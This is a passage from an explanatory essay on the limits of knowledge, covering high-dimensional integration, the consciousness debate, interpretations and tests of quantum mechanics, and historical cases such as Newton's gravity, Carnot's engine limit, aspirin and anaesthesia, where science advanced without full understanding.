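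Valuing a pool of mortgages shows even more clearly how a barrier can depend on the way a problem is formulated. Homeowners can refinance a 30-year mortgage in any month, so calculating the pool's value involves 30 × 12 = 360 variables. Averaging the value over everything that might happen means finding an integral in 360 dimensions. Suppose that each variable runs from 0 to 1, that the function never changes too steeply, and that an analyst wants the average to within 0.01.

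With one variable she needs about 1/0.01 = 100 evenly spaced points. With two variables she needs a grid of 100² = 10,000 points, and with three she needs a million. With 360 she needs about

100^360 = 10^720

points, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A cleverer choice of points will not save her. Traub (1998), in *A Continuous Model of Computation*, gives the least possible cost as of the order of (1/ε)^d for an error of ε with d variables. This holds for every method that guarantees the error for every such function, including methods that nobody has invented. The reason is that the function could do something unexpected between the points where she checks it.

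Now suppose she picks n points at random and averages the function's values there. The typical error is s/√n, where s measures how much the values vary. If s is about 1, then 10,000 points give an error of about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The number of variables does not appear in the formula. So she needs about 10^4 points instead of 10^720, and an ordinary laptop can do it.

The theorem about 10^720 is still true, but it doesn't apply to her method because she has given up the guarantee. An unlucky choice of points can give a larger error, just as an opinion poll can be wrong about the winner. For most purposes, that risk is worth taking. In the terms used for Caesar's breakfast, she has changed the standard for knowing, which makes a hopeless question easy to answer.

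Random sampling does not always help. In 1987 Greg Wasilkowski showed that it does not help with reconstructing a surface from a limited number of measurements. That problem becomes easier if we assume which surfaces are likely and require only that the error be small on average. Traub reports that for certain other problems, no weakening of the guarantee is enough.

### Why some claims fell and others stand

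Comte concluded from the methods of his day that nobody would ever do better, and one new method refuted him. Gödel, Turing, and Cubitt and colleagues proved their claims from stated assumptions. Their proofs cover every method of the stated kind, including those nobody has thought of, so a new invention cannot refute them. Someone would have to find a mistake in the proof or show that an assumption does not hold in the case at hand.

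The claims that stand are also much narrower, which makes them easier to get right. Comte wrote "by any means", whereas Gödel's theorem shows only that a given system of axioms will leave something undecided. Limits derived from physics, such as the one set by the speed of light, hold as long as the physics does. These examples are hardly a fair sample, since people remember failed predictions because they are embarrassing, and nobody has counted the forgotten ones that have held up so far.

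Du Bois-Reymond's claim about consciousness does not fit either description. He imagined a mind that knew everything about every atom in the brain and argued that it still could not explain why there is any feeling, so better instruments than those of 1872 would not refute him. Neuroscientists have since learned a lot about which brain activity accompanies which experiences, but he could have accepted all of it, because he was asking why that activity comes with any experience at all.

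Yet he did not have a proof either. His argument depends on the claim that no conceivable connection leads from moving atoms to a feeling, and his evidence is that he and others could not conceive of one. But people are often bad at judging what their successors will be able to conceive of. Comte, for example, could not conceive of how starlight might reveal a star's chemistry.

Consciousness differs from Comte's example of the stars in two ways. Once chemists knew which colours sodium gives off in the laboratory, they could look for the same colours in sunlight, but each person has direct access only to their own feelings, so researchers must rely on what other people report. It is also easier to say what would count as knowing the composition of a star than what would count as explaining a feeling. If an explanation has to make it obvious why a certain brain state hurts, there may never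 be one. The prospects are better if a well-tested theory of which physical systems have which experiences is enough, though it isn't clear how anyone would test such a theory on creatures that cannot report what they feel.

Traub notes that some people believe consciousness is unknowable. For now it is better described as unknown, because nobody has shown that it can't be explained. But du Bois-Reymond's argument is harder to dismiss than Comte's, and a century and a half of better instruments has done little to weaken it.

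## What quantum mechanics leaves unknown and what it makes unknowable

Rescher counted the moment at which an unstable atom will decay among the things nobody can know. Physicists can use quantum mechanics, their theory of atoms, electrons and light, to calculate the chance that the atom will decay in the next hour, but nobody has found a way to improve on that prediction by studying the atom more closely. Physicists still disagree about whether there is a hidden fact about when the atom will decay or no such fact.

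### States and probabilities

Physicists describe an electron by its quantum state. They can write this state as a wavefunction, ψ, which assigns a number called an amplitude to every place where the electron might turn up. Amplitudes can be negative, and in general they are complex numbers, which have both a size and an angle. As long as nobody measures the electron, an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926 determines how ψ changes, with no element of chance.

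Chance enters with the Born rule, which Max Born proposed in the same year. The probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. Measuring an electron's spin along a chosen direction always gives either "up" or "down". If the amplitudes are 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down, the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. A physicist who finds "up" will find it again if she immediately repeats the measurement, so after the first result she gives the electron a new state, with amplitude 1 for up and 0 for down. Textbooks call this change the collapse of the wavefunction.

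The double-slit experiment makes it hard to believe that amplitudes express only ignorance, as the odds on a horse do. Electrons pass through a plate with two slits and land on a screen. Suppose that for one spot on the screen the amplitude is 0.1 through the left slit and −0.1 through the right. With either slit open alone, 1% of the electrons land there. With both open, the amplitudes add up to zero, so no electrons land there. If each electron went through one slit and the other slit made no difference to it, opening a second slit could not keep electrons away from that spot.

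The measurement problem arises because a measuring device is made of atoms, so Schrödinger's equation should apply to it too. For the spin above, the equation gives a combined state with amplitude 0.6 for "spin up and device showing up" and 0.8 for "spin down and device showing down". But people who look at the device only ever see one result. The collapse rule gives them one, but no textbook states exactly which physical processes count as measurements and trigger it.

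### The electron's magnetism

Physicists can calculate extremely well without solving the measurement problem. An electron, for example, acts as a tiny magnet. In a suitable unit its strength would be exactly 1 by an equation that Paul Dirac published in 1928, but quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles, adds small corrections. The largest is α/2π, where α, the fine structure constant, measures the strength of the electromagnetic force and is about 1/137.036. That gives

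1 + 1/(2π × 137.036) ≈ 1.0011614.

Further corrections involve α², α³ and so on. Theorists have worked them out as far as α⁵, which took 12,672 pieces of calculation, known as Feynman diagrams (Gabrielse and Venanzoni, 2025, *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments*).

Fan, Myers and colleagues measured the same number in *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (2022). They held a single electron in a magnetic field, in a trap at a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero. The electron circled about 149 billion times a second, and its spin turned about 173 million times a second faster. Apart from small corrections, the strength of the electron's magnet is the ratio of the spin rate to the circling rate, 1 + 173 million/149 billion, or about 1.00116. Both rates are proportional to the field, so the field's strength cancels out. The final result, published in a journal in 2023, was 1.00115965218059,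 with an uncertainty of 1.3 parts in 10^13.

Theory and measurement agree to about 1 part in 10^12. An equally accurate prediction of the distance to the Moon would be wrong by less than half a millimetre.

The comparison could be ten times more precise if physicists agreed on α, which theorists have to take from other experiments. The two best values, one from caesium atoms in 2018 and one from rubidium atoms in 2020, differ by more than five standard deviations, far more than chance would explain. In August 2026, *Technical Proposal for the Atom Interferometer CERN Experiment (AICE) Facility* still listed this discrepancy among the problems to work on. Theorists also disagreed about part of the α⁵ term. Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment*, traced that disagreement to 98 diagrams and recalculated them.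 These are ordinary unknowns, in which somebody has probably made a mistake that more work should find.

### The uncertainty relation

Other gaps follow from the theory itself. The best known is the uncertainty relation,

Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2.

Here Δx is the spread (standard deviation) in the positions physicists measure for many particles prepared in the same state. Δp is the spread in momentum (mass times velocity) when they measure that instead. The constant ħ is about 1.055 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

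Suppose an electron is confined so that Δx is 10^-10 metres, about the size of an atom. Its mass is 9.11 × 10^-31 kilograms, so the spread in its velocity is at least

1.055 × 10^-34 / (2 × 9.11 × 10^-31 × 10^-10) ≈ 5.8 × 10^5 metres per second,

or about 580 kilometres per second. For a speck of dust weighing a millionth of a gram, the same Δx allows a spread so small that the speck would drift less than 20 billionths of a metre in a year, which is why nobody notices the effect in everyday life.

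An electron's momentum depends on the wavelength of its wavefunction. A wave with one exact wavelength goes on forever, and a short pulse is a mixture of many wavelengths, so no wavefunction can have both a sharp position and a sharp momentum. Better instruments would not help, because the uncertainty doesn't come from the instrument jolting the electron, as people often suppose. If quantum mechanics is right, nobody can prepare an electron so that its position and velocity are both more predictable than the uncertainty principle allows.

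The uncertainty relation describes the spread of measurement results. It does not settle whether an electron has an exact position and velocity that its quantum state leaves out. Werner Heisenberg, who discovered the relation in 1927, took it to show that talk of a particle's path is meaningless, but the relation alone does not establish that.

### Bell's test for hidden variables

Physicists use the term "hidden variable" for anything that the quantum state leaves out. Einstein thought the state was an incomplete description, and for decades this looked like a purely philosophical opinion. In 1964 John Bell found a way to test a large class of hidden-variable theories. John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt later gave the test its usual form, called CHSH after their initials.

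Imagine two boxes far apart. In each trial, each box receives a random input, 0 or 1, and produces an output, +1 or −1. Suppose that each box already holds an answer for either input, and that the input to one box cannot affect the other. Call the first box's answers x₀ and x₁ and the second box's y₀ and y₁. Then

x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ − x₁y₁ = x₀(y₀ + y₁) + x₁(y₀ − y₁).

If y₀ and y₁ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, it is the other way round. So the total is 2 or −2 in every trial, and its average cannot be more than 2.

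Nobody can see all four answers in one trial, because each box receives only one input, so the experimenters average the product of the outputs for each of the four pairs of inputs. They then combine the averages in the same way to get a number called S. This works if the inputs are independent of the answers in the boxes, because then the trials with each pair of inputs are a fair sample of all the trials. Boxes that toss coins internally cannot exceed the limit either, since we can count the results of the tosses as part of what the boxes hold.

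Now put an electron in each box and prepare the two in an entangled state, a joint state in which neither electron has a state of its own. In the state used here, spins measured along the same direction always come out opposite. The input decides the direction in which a box measures its electron's spin. When the two directions differ by an angle θ, quantum mechanics gives −cos θ for the average product of the outputs. It is possible to choose the directions so that θ is 135° for the first three pairs of inputs and 45° for the last. The averages are then about 0.707 three times and −0.707 once, so

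S = 0.707 + 0.707 + 0.707 − (−0.707) ≈ 2.83,

or exactly 2√2. No boxes with ready answers can do this.

Experimenters had reported values above 2 for decades, but always with a loophole. In some experiments, a signal at the speed of light could have passed between the boxes in time to affect the results. In others, the detectors missed many of the particles, and the ones they caught might have been unrepresentative. Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes at once, using single electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart in Delft. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover that distance, and they chose each input and read out the spin within 4.18 microseconds.

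To entangle the electrons, the experimenters made each one emit a photon towards a third laboratory between the two. A certain pattern of photon detections there showed that the attempt had worked. They counted every successful attempt as a trial, so missing particles could not distort the result. About one attempt in 150 million succeeded. In 220 hours they collected 245 trials and found S = 2.42 ± 0.20.

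By itself this is fairly weak evidence. Hensen and colleagues calculated that boxes obeying Bell's assumptions, even if their outputs could depend on every earlier trial, would have at most a 0.039 probability of doing this well by luck. But *Loophole-Free Bell Tests and the Falsification of Local Realism* (2018) describes loophole-free tests that two other groups carried out with photons in 2015. Luck was a far less likely explanation of their results.

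If the inputs are independent of what the boxes hold, these experiments rule out local hidden variables, meaning answers fixed in advance that nothing far away can influence. Hidden variables that influence each other at a distance remain possible, though nobody could use that influence to send a message.

The proviso leaves another possibility, that something in the distant past arranged for the inputs and the particles to match. No experiment can completely exclude this, because whatever chooses the inputs has a past too, but few physicists take it seriously. The same objection could be raised against any randomised medical trial, since something might have arranged for the drug to go to the patients who were going to recover anyway.

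In 1932 John von Neumann claimed a much stronger result, that no hidden variables could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics, but his proof assumed too much. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that does reproduce them. Forty years later, Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghí, in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*, noted that people were still repeating von Neumann's claim.

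### Whether there is a moment of decay to know

In Bohm's theory, now called Bohmian mechanics, every particle has an exact position at all times, and the wavefunction guides its motion. For one particle moving along a line, the velocity is

v = (ħ/m) × dφ/dx,

where m is the particle's mass and φ is the angle of ψ at the place where the particle is. When particles are entangled, the velocity of each depends on where all the others are, however distant, so the theory is not local and Bell's limit does not apply to it. Nothing happens by chance. When Rescher's atom decays, a particle escapes from its nucleus, and that particle's present position, together with the wavefunction, settles when it will escape. The moment of decay is already a fact.

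Dürr and colleagues argue that nobody can find out a particle's exact position. Whatever a person knows about a particle has to be recorded somewhere outside it, in a brain, a notebook or an instrument. They show that, given the particle's wavefunction, the particle's position is statistically independent of the positions of everything outside it. So no record can give the position more precisely than the Born rule does. A more accurate measurement narrows the range of possible positions, but it also narrows the wavefunction, and the Born rule then applies to the new wavefunction. They call this limit "absolute uncertainty" and say that no present or future technology can overcome it.

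The argument limits only what people can know about the present. Someone who prepares a particle with a known wavefunction and then measures its position knows what both were just before the measurement, but the measurement has changed the wavefunction.

It also assumes that the universe began in what Dürr and colleagues call a typical arrangement of particles, where the Born rule itself defines what is typical. Antony Valentini, another defender of hidden variables, has suggested that the early universe may not have been typical in this sense. If some particles still departed from the Born rule, people could learn more than the rule allows, but nobody has found any such particles.

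Niels Bohr and Heisenberg would have rejected this picture. In the Copenhagen interpretation, a loose combination of their views, a particle's properties are not fixed until somebody measures them. An atom that has not decayed has no set time of decay for anyone to discover. Some physicists go further and treat the wavefunction as a summary of what people know or expect. At a conference in 2025, Anton Zeilinger said, "There is no quantum world." Alain Aspect, who shared a Nobel Prize with him, replied that he disagreed.

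In 1957 Hugh Everett gave a different answer, now called the many-worlds interpretation. He kept Schrödinger's equation and dropped the collapse. If a Geiger counter stands next to the atom for an hour, the result is a combined state with one part in which the counter has clicked and a physicist has heard it, and another in which neither has happened. On his view both parts, or branches, are real. The atom decays at different moments in different branches, so the question "when will it decay?" has no single answer.

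Before the hour starts, a physicist who accepts Everett's interpretation and knows the wavefunction knows everything there is to know about the atom's future. She still can't say what she will hear, because she will have successors in different branches who hear different things. If she wears earplugs, there will then be a fact she doesn't know, which is what branch she is in, but she can find out by looking at the counter's display.

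The meaning of probability is harder to explain on this view. For the spin with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, each result occurs in some branch, so it is not obvious why anyone should expect "down" 64% of the time. Everett's followers have offered several derivations of the Born rule, but critics reply that these derivations assume what they are meant to prove.

If Bohmian mechanics is true, the moment of decay is hidden, as Rescher thought, but on the other two views nothing is hidden.

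### What physicists believe

In 2025 *Nature* asked physicists which interpretation of quantum mechanics they favoured. It e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published work involving the theory, also invited people at a centenary conference, and received just over 1,100 replies. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of *Nature*'s report, gives the results. The Copenhagen interpretation came first with 36%, followed by views that treat quantum mechanics as only about information or knowledge (17%) and many-worlds (15%). Bohmian mechanics had 7%, and about 4% chose theories in which the wavefunction collapses by itself.

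Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and the people who did may care more about the subject than most. Many of them seem to hold their views loosely, since only 24% thought their favourite interpretation was correct and the rest called it adequate or useful. Among supporters of Copenhagen, 29% said the wavefunction represents something real and 63% said it is only information about results. Only 20% of those who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations chose Copenhagen. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports a similar variety of views at every career stage, so the disagreement is not simply between old and young.

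*Nature* also asked whether an electron that nobody observes goes through both slits in the double-slit experiment. Of the respondents, 31% said yes, 14% said no, and 48% called the question meaningless, so they did not think there was an unknown answer to find.

### Interpretations that no experiment can separate

Experiments cannot decide between some of the rival views as long as the results keep matching the predictions of quantum mechanics, though 58% of the respondents thought they would help settle the disagreement.

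In Bohmian mechanics, if the particles' positions follow the Born rule at one time, the guiding equation ensures that they follow it at every later time. The result of any experiment is eventually recorded in the position of something, such as a pointer or the ink on a printout, so Bohmian mechanics gives every possible result the same probability as the textbook rules do. Many-worlds uses Schrödinger's equation unchanged, and it gives the same probabilities too if its supporters can justify the Born rule.

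People have still tried to test Bohm's theory against standard quantum mechanics. In 2025 a group reported in *Nature* on light in two linked channels, in a region that the particles would not have enough energy to enter under classical physics. The group worked out the particles' speed from how the light passed from one channel to the other. Under Bohm's equation the particles there should stand still, so the group claimed that the result challenged his theory. *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"* (2025) objects that the two theories predict the same results, so the experiment could not contradict Bohm without also contradicting standard quantum mechanics.

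The experimenters stood by their claim in *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics* (2025), but the objection seems right. They inferred the speed from where the light went, and Bohmian mechanics predicts the same distribution of light. The remaining dispute is over whether the inferred quantity should be called the particles' speed.

Experiments could in principle show whether collapse is a real physical event. If somebody could isolate a whole laboratory, including the physicist, and bring its branches back together, the branches would interfere like the two paths in the double-slit experiment, but only if no collapse had happened. Nobody can do this with anything close to that size. Even seeing the interference would not decide between Bohm's and Everett's interpretations, since neither includes collapse.

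A physicist could still choose between the interpretations for reasons other than experiment. Bohmian mechanics gives a single world with definite positions, but its instant influence between distant particles is hard to fit with Einstein's relativity. Many-worlds has no such influence, but it has an enormous number of branches. Three-quarters of *Nature*'s respondents expected a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics, and such a theory might make one interpretation much more natural than the others. The right interpretation is therefore unknowable by experiment if quantum mechanics is exactly correct, but nobody knows whether it is.

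### Collapse theories

Theories in which the wavefunction collapses by itself make different predictions from standard quantum mechanics, so experimenters can test them. In 1986 GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber added random collapses to Schrödinger's equation. In their theory each particle collapses to a region about 10^-7 metres wide about once in 10^16 seconds, or 300 million years, so a collapse almost never affects a single electron. A pointer with 10^23 particles undergoes about 10 million collapses a second, and because its particles are entangled, one collapse is enough to leave the whole pointer in one place. That would solve the measurement problem without giving measurement a special role.

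The collapses also jostle charged particles, which should make them give off faint X-rays. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, looked for these with a dark-matter detector that holds 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon deep under a mountain in Italy. They tested a later version of the theory, continuous spontaneous localization, in which the amount of radiation depends on the collapse rate divided by the square of the width. The values from 1986 give

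10^-16 / (10^-7)² = 0.01

in units of one per second per square metre. The researchers found no sign of the extra X-rays and concluded, with 95% confidence, that the true figure is below 0.0037. This was the first experiment to exclude the values originally proposed.

A defender of collapse can lower the proposed collapse rate only so far. If collapses are too rare, a visible object could stay in two places long enough for somebody to notice, and the theory would no longer explain why people see only one result. Theorists often set the minimum rate by requiring a barely visible disc to collapse within about a hundredth of a second, roughly the shortest time the eye can resolve. *Exploring the Effects of Mass Dependence in Spontaneous Collapse Models* (2025) considers a variant in which collapse depends differently on mass, and finds that the experiments rule out every rate above this minimum.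 The minimum is debatable because it depends on what counts as seeing a definite result.

Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose separately proposed that gravity causes collapse. In their proposals, an object in two places at once lasts for a time of about

τ = ħ/E,

where E is a gravitational energy calculated from the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For pointlike particles E would be infinite, so the theory has to spread each particle's mass over some width R₀. Penrose suggested using the actual spread of the atomic nuclei, which in a cold germanium crystal is about 5 × 10^-12 metres. Diósi supplied equations for the collapse itself, and these imply radiation.

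In 2021 physicists at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy reported a search for that radiation using a germanium detector, which had run for about 62 days. In their formula, the expected number of signals is 1.8 × 10^-29/R₀³, with R₀ in metres, so Penrose's value implies about 140,000. The detector recorded 576, and known radioactivity could explain about 506 of them. The researchers concluded that R₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10^-11 metres, ten times Penrose's value. The XENONnT result has since raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10^-10 metres.

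This does not show that gravity does not cause collapse, although some people took it that way. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The experiment excluded Diósi's equations combined with Penrose's choice of R₀. A larger R₀ is still possible, and so are equations in which the random disturbance has weaker high frequencies and so produces fewer energetic photons. The continuous theory that Aprile and colleagues tested could also survive with a disturbance of this kind. Penrose gave only the formula for τ and no equations for the collapse, so his proposal predicts nothing about radiation. The paper's logic is sound, although Diósi is one of its authors and has an interest in which theories survive.

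To test Penrose's formula directly, experimenters would have to put a small mirror in two places at once and measure how long it stayed that way. Physicists proposed such an experiment years ago, but nobody can yet isolate a mirror well enough from heat and other disturbances to carry it out.

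## How scientists work with things they do not fully understand

Physicists disagree about whether an unobserved electron has a position, but they can still calculate the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion. Scientists in other fields have also worked for decades, sometimes centuries, with laws, machines and drugs that nobody could fully explain.

### "Shut up and calculate"

In an April 1989 *Physics Today* column, the physicist David Mermin wrote that if he had to sum up in one sentence what the Copenhagen interpretation meant to him, it would be "Shut up and calculate!" In *Could Feynman Have Said This?*, Mermin (2004) calls the phrase snide and "mindlessly dismissive". He had been thinking of his Harvard professors, who answered his questions about the meaning of quantum mechanics by telling him he would never get a PhD if he let such frivolities distract him.

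Many people credit the phrase to Richard Feynman. Mermin had forgotten writing it, and when he saw it credited to Feynman, he feared he had stolen a famous remark, so he asked his readers for evidence. More than 40 replied, he reports in *Misattribution and the Matthew Effect*, but none could cite a text or remember Feynman saying it.

Physicists can use the mathematics of quantum mechanics without settling how to interpret it. They need only the mathematics to work out, for example, which colours of light hydrogen gives off. They also used it to explain chemical bonds and the flow of electrons in semiconductors, and engineers used the results to build transistors and lasers.

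But John Bell found his test for hidden variables by working on the kind of question that Mermin's professors wanted him to drop. Hardly anyone noticed the test for several years after 1964, and John Clauser, who carried out an early version in 1972, had trouble finding a university post. Entanglement has since become useful, for example in detecting eavesdroppers on a coded message. Mermin thinks he probably turned out "much the better" for his professors' advice. It may be good advice for a graduate student who needs results within a few years, but if every physicist had taken it, nobody would have discovered that experiments could settle part of the dispute.

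### Newton on gravity

Isaac Newton's law of gravity says that two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between their centres and G is a constant. Newton checked the law against the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should fall towards the Earth with an acceleration of

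9.8 / 60² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared.

The Moon circles the Earth every 27.3 days at a distance of about 384,000 kilometres. Staying in that orbit requires an acceleration of about 0.0027 metres per second squared, which matches the Earth's gravity at that distance if gravity weakens with the square of distance. The force that pulls an apple to the ground can therefore account for the Moon's orbit.

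Newton's law of gravity gives the strength of the force but doesn't explain how the Earth can pull on something so far away. In the penultimate paragraph of the *Principia* (1713), Newton admitted that he had not found the cause of gravity, and added, "Hypotheses I make not." The paragraph belongs to the book's closing essay, the *General Scholium*, which one introduction describes as partly an answer to Leibniz and the followers of Descartes. Newton's law fitted the observations, but it had no mechanism like the Cartesians' whirlpools of invisible matter, which were supposed to carry the planets round.

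On a University of Otago blog, Kirsten Walsh asks whether Newton was being honest, since he explained the tides and the orbits by gravity, which might itself look like a hypothesis. Newton would reply that he counted as a hypothesis only what he could not deduce from observations. He had worked out the force from measured orbits, but none of his measurements favoured one cause of the force over another. This defence is fair, but "deduce" is too strong a word for inferring a law about all matter from a few planets and moons.

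Because Newton's law of gravity gave exact predictions, astronomers could tell when something was wrong. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the law was right and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later tried the same explanation for Mercury, whose orbit turns faster than the law predicts by about 43 seconds of arc (roughly an eightieth of a degree) per century, but nobody found the planet he proposed. In 1915 Albert Einstein accounted for the difference with a new theory, in which matter curves space and time. His theory gave physicists a better law and part of the cause that Newton lacked, but it does not explain why matter curves space and time.

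### Steam engines and thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before anyone had a theory of how much work heat could do. James Watt and others made such engines far more efficient, largely by trial and error. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained in his book *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that attempts to improve the engines were "still directed almost by chance". He wanted to know whether there was a limit to how much they could be improved, and whether air or some other vapour would work better than steam.

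His answer was that there is a limit, and that it depends only on the temperatures between which the heat passes. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) describes how Rudolf Clausius later used this principle to define entropy, a quantity that a body gains or loses when heat enters or leaves it. The change in entropy is the heat divided by the temperature, measured from absolute zero. An ideal engine takes heat Qh from a boiler at temperature Th and gives up heat Qc to a condenser at temperature Tc without increasing the total entropy, so Qh/Th = Qc/Tc. The work it does is Qh − Qc, and the share of the heat that it turns into work is

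(Qh − Qc)/Qh = 1 − Tc/Th.

The Fowey Consols mine in Cornwall had one of the most economical pumping engines of its time. If its boiler was at about 140°C (413 kelvins) and its condenser at about 30°C (303 kelvins), then the limit was

1 − 303/413 ≈ 0.27.

In its best reported test, the Fowey engine turned about 18% of the heat into work. A good Cornish engine in ordinary use managed about 8%, and many factory engines less than 3%. An engineer who knew the limit could see that most engines had plenty of room for improvement, but that the Fowey engine had already reached two-thirds of its 27% limit. To raise that limit, its owners would need hotter steam or a colder condenser. Some inventors had built engines that ran on alcohol vapour, hoping to get more work from the heat, but the limit for alcohol is no higher at the same temperatures.

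Physicists argue for the limit by imagining an engine that exceeds it. From 1,000 joules of heat, an ideal engine between these temperatures does 266 joules of work and releases 734 to the condenser. The imagined engine would do 300 joules of work and release 700. Then 266 of its 300 joules could drive the ideal engine backwards, as a refrigerator, which would take 734 joules out of the condenser and put 1,000 back into the boiler. The boiler would end up with no net loss of heat, and 34 joules of work would be left over.

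Carnot believed that heat was an indestructible substance, caloric, which passes through an engine as water passes over a mill wheel. On that view the condenser would also end up as it began, so the 34 joules would come from nothing, and he rejected this as perpetual motion. But he was wrong about heat, because engines convert some of it into work. The condenser would lose 34 joules of heat and energy would be conserved, so his argument fails as it stands. Clausius and William Thomson each repaired it with a new assumption. Thomson assumed that no engine can do work merely by cooling something below the temperature of its surroundings, which is one form of the second law of thermodynamics. If an engine could do this, a ship could run on the heat of the sea.

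Engineers built useful machines without a theory, and Carnot then derived the correct limit on the efficiency of heat engines from a wrong theory of heat. He had some doubts about the theory himself, and wrote that its main principles needed the most careful examination.

### Aspirin

In 1763 Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported that he had treated 50 feverish patients with willow bark. His report was weak evidence, because most fevers pass anyway and he had no untreated patients for comparison, but willow does contain a compound related to aspirin. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made pure aspirin in 1897, and the company registered the name on 1 February 1899. Nobody knew how the drug worked, but by 1904 Bayer was making 25,823 kilograms of it a year, according to *Acetylsalicylic Acid*, enough for about 50 million half-gram tablets.

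According to the Nobel Prize's *John R. Vane*, John Vane discovered in 1971 that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, hormone-like substances that it produces when under attack. Prostaglandins contribute to pain and fever but also protect the stomach lining, so his discovery explained why the drug upsets some people's stomachs. The review *Aspirin* adds that later researchers explained its effect on blood clotting. Aspirin disables an enzyme in platelets, the cell fragments that form clots. Platelets can't replace the enzyme, so even a small dose affects them for the rest of their lives, about ten days.

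Doctors can learn whether a drug works without knowing how it works, if they test it properly. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988) reports a trial in 417 hospitals of 17,187 patients who had probably just had a heart attack. Patients were randomly assigned to get aspirin or a dummy pill. With so many patients, the two groups were almost certain to be alike in age, weight and everything else that affects survival, including things nobody had thought of. Primary Care Notebook gives the death rates as 9.4% with aspirin and 11.8% without. The difference is 24 deaths per thousand patients, about five times the standard error (roughly 5 per thousand), so luck is a very poor explanation.

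By 1988 doctors knew how aspirin affects clotting, which gave them a reason to test it. But the result did not depend on that knowledge, and a drug with no known mechanism could have passed the same test.

### General anaesthesia

William Morton demonstrated surgery under ether in Boston in 1846. *Windows to Consciousness* cites an estimate that more than 300 million patients a year now receive general anaesthesia, and researchers can still only partly explain how it works.

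Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton noticed that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. This suggested that anaesthetics act by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But some substances that dissolve well in oil do not cause anaesthesia. Researchers turned to proteins in the membranes, especially the channels that let charged atoms through, and more recently to circuits of nerve cells. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* notes that it is still unclear which of these proteins matter most. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reviews evidence that anaesthetics usually disrupt coordination between parts of the brain without silencing the brain, and that ketamine does this differently from propofol.

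Anaesthetists rely on measurements to use drugs they do not fully understand. They know from experiments what concentration of a gas in the lungs stops half of patients from moving when a surgeon cuts the skin, and they adjust the dose for age and other drugs. During the operation they monitor the patient's heartbeat, blood pressure, oxygen and breathing, so they can correct most problems within minutes.

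These instruments show whether the patient is alive and stable, but none of them measures consciousness directly. Kordas warns that a patient who does not respond, and remembers nothing afterwards, may still have experienced something. In one test, a doctor uses a tight cuff to keep the muscle-relaxing drug out of one forearm and then asks the patient to squeeze a hand. Some patients do, although they look unconscious and later recall nothing. Without a better theory, it is hard to know what a reliable monitor of consciousness should measure.

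### Why small details often do not matter

Carnot did not need to know what was inside the cylinder to find his limit. In physics, a theory that deliberately leaves out finer details is called an effective theory, and the user can often calculate how much the omission matters. School physics, for example, gives the energy needed to lift a mass m to a height h as mgh, which treats gravity as equally strong at every height. Newton's law gives

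mgh / (1 + h/R),

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres. For a building 100 metres high, the simpler formula is wrong by less than two thousandths of a percent. For a space station at 400 kilometres it is wrong by about 6%.

The simpler formula can even come first. In 1934 Enrico Fermi published a theory of beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and gives off an electron and another light particle. He treated this as happening at a single point. Physicists now know that a heavy particle, the W boson, carries the force over a tiny distance, but nobody detected one until 1983. Its contribution is roughly proportional to

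1/(M² − E²) = (1/M²) × (1 + E²/M² + …),

where M is the W's mass and E is the energy that passes through it, in the same units. M is about 80 billion electronvolts and E is typically about a million, so E²/M² is less than one part in a billion. At these energies the W does hardly anything except fix the constant 1/M² at the front. Fermi could take that constant from measured decay rates without knowing that the W existed.

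His theory gives probabilities greater than 1 for collisions at several hundred billion electronvolts, so it must fail somewhere below that energy.

Averaging can also remove details. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10^25 molecules, and their random motions almost cancel out, so an engineer designing a pipe needs only the water's density, its viscosity (how thick it is) and a few other measured numbers. Engineers were using such numbers while physicists still disagreed about whether atoms existed.

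A small detail can have a large effect if the system copies or amplifies it. Sickle-cell disease comes from a change to a single letter of a gene. The body copies that change into all its cells, and every red blood cell contains haemoglobin made from the faulty instructions, so the change does not average out. Before scientists ignore a detail, they need some reason to think its effect shrinks at the scale they care about.

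### Semmelweis and thalidomide

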